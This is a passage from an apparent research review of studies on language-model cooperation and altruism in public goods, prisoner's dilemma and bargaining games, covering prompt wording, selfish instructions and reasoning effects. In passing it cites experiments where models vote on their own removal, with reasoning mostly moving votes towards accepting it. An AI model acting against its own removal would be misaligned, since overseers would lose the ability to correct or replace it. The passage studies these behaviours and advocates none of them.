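The contract setting is also a poor test of sacrifice for a group, because the partners split a pool that is never multiplied. If you report 93 and your partner reports nothing, you lose 46.5 and your partner gains 46.5, so your combined payoff doesn't change. The 100% rates are better evidence that models keep promises and report figures honestly than that they give things up for others.

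In the prisoner's dilemma, even the contract did not get every model to cooperate. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated at most 4% of the time in any setting of that game. The prompt lists "Report zero earnings" as a numbered option and gives the payoffs for each combination of choices. Backmann and colleagues suggest that stating the selfish option so plainly may make it look legitimate. This format also replaces a request for a figure with a choice between two strategies, which may be enough to make a reasoning model compare payoffs.

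Paraphrasing the prompts changed cooperation by only 1.8 points on average. But this was tested only with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in two situations. In the main results, cooperation was already at 100% or below 2% in three of the four combinations of model and situation, so wording had little room to show an effect.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a lighter rewrite that kept the rules but called the game a "community project initiative" and the players community members. Llama contributed 94% with both wordings. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 46% of its decisions, down from 69% with the original wording. The researchers conclude that phrasing matters little, but a 23-point drop isn't trivial if it is real, and they ran the rewritten version only once. One of the new prompts also asked the model to consider the best approach "potentially for the community's overall success",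 which hints at cooperation in addition to changing the setting.

### Telling newer models to put themselves first

Willis, Zhao and colleagues reported in the original abstract of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when the models put individual gain first. The revised paper drops the comparison with older models and tests three recent ones. Willis and colleagues told each model to write a selfish or a collective strategy and then turn it into code, and their instructions used four synonyms for each attitude.

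In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies contributed 68% of the time when the instruction was collective and 8% when it was selfish. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Groups made up only of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies earned close to the lowest total possible.

Every strategy followed an instruction, so these results don't show that newer models are selfish without one. A model that is better at carrying out instructions will do more damage when told to look after itself, just as the models voting on their own removal followed whichever note they had read. An altruism rate from a neutral vignette would not predict how the same model behaves when a user asks it to maximise the user's profit.

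### Whether the 2024 gap carries over

None of the four models in Cheung and colleagues' first study, which included GPT-4o, was a reasoning model. GPT-4o's contributions fell by about two-thirds when Li and Shirado made it reason. Leading models now usually reason before answering, so the altruism gap of 2024 could be smaller today or could have reversed.

In Rehm's ballots, however, extended reasoning mostly moved votes towards accepting removal, which is the self-sacrificing choice. Reasoning may make models follow whatever the prompt presents as being at stake, which would explain both results. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) similarly predicts that, in games, reasoning should shift behaviour towards the stated incentives, reducing cooperation where defection has the higher payoff and increasing it where cooperation does.

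Bin Tareaf changed a bargaining game so that rejecting an offer paid 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse anything lower. Of the models he tested, only the one trained to reason set its cutoff at 40 points.

Vignettes rarely specify a payoff to follow. In the job story, your misery and the benefit to many other people are both at stake, but neither has a point value. A reasoning model might treat your happiness as the incentive, or it might conclude that the welfare of many people outweighs it, and results from the games can't show which it would do.

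Models may also behave differently in public goods games than in drought stories because their training data covers these games extensively, including the textbook conclusion that a rational player contributes nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons that models gave for their contributions. Textbook arguments about equilibrium strategies appeared in 36% of o1-mini's explanations and 4% of those from the models that kept cooperating. Moral considerations appeared in less than 2% for both. A drought story is much more likely to prompt moral reasoning, even in a model that would reason its way to keeping every token in a public goods game.

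The stories also describe people in need. If fairness does influence o1's choices, a neighbour whose tap has run dry should affect them more than a player who already has 100 points.

A direct test would present the same payoffs as a moral story and as a bare game. In the story, four households could share a failing well, and each $100 a household spent on repairs would save the four of them a total of $200 on water. Researchers would give both versions to people and to one model, with the model's reasoning on and off. If reasoning lowered contributions only in the bare game, results from points games would be weak evidence about vignettes. If it lowered them in the story too, the 2024 altruism rates would probably be too high for current models.
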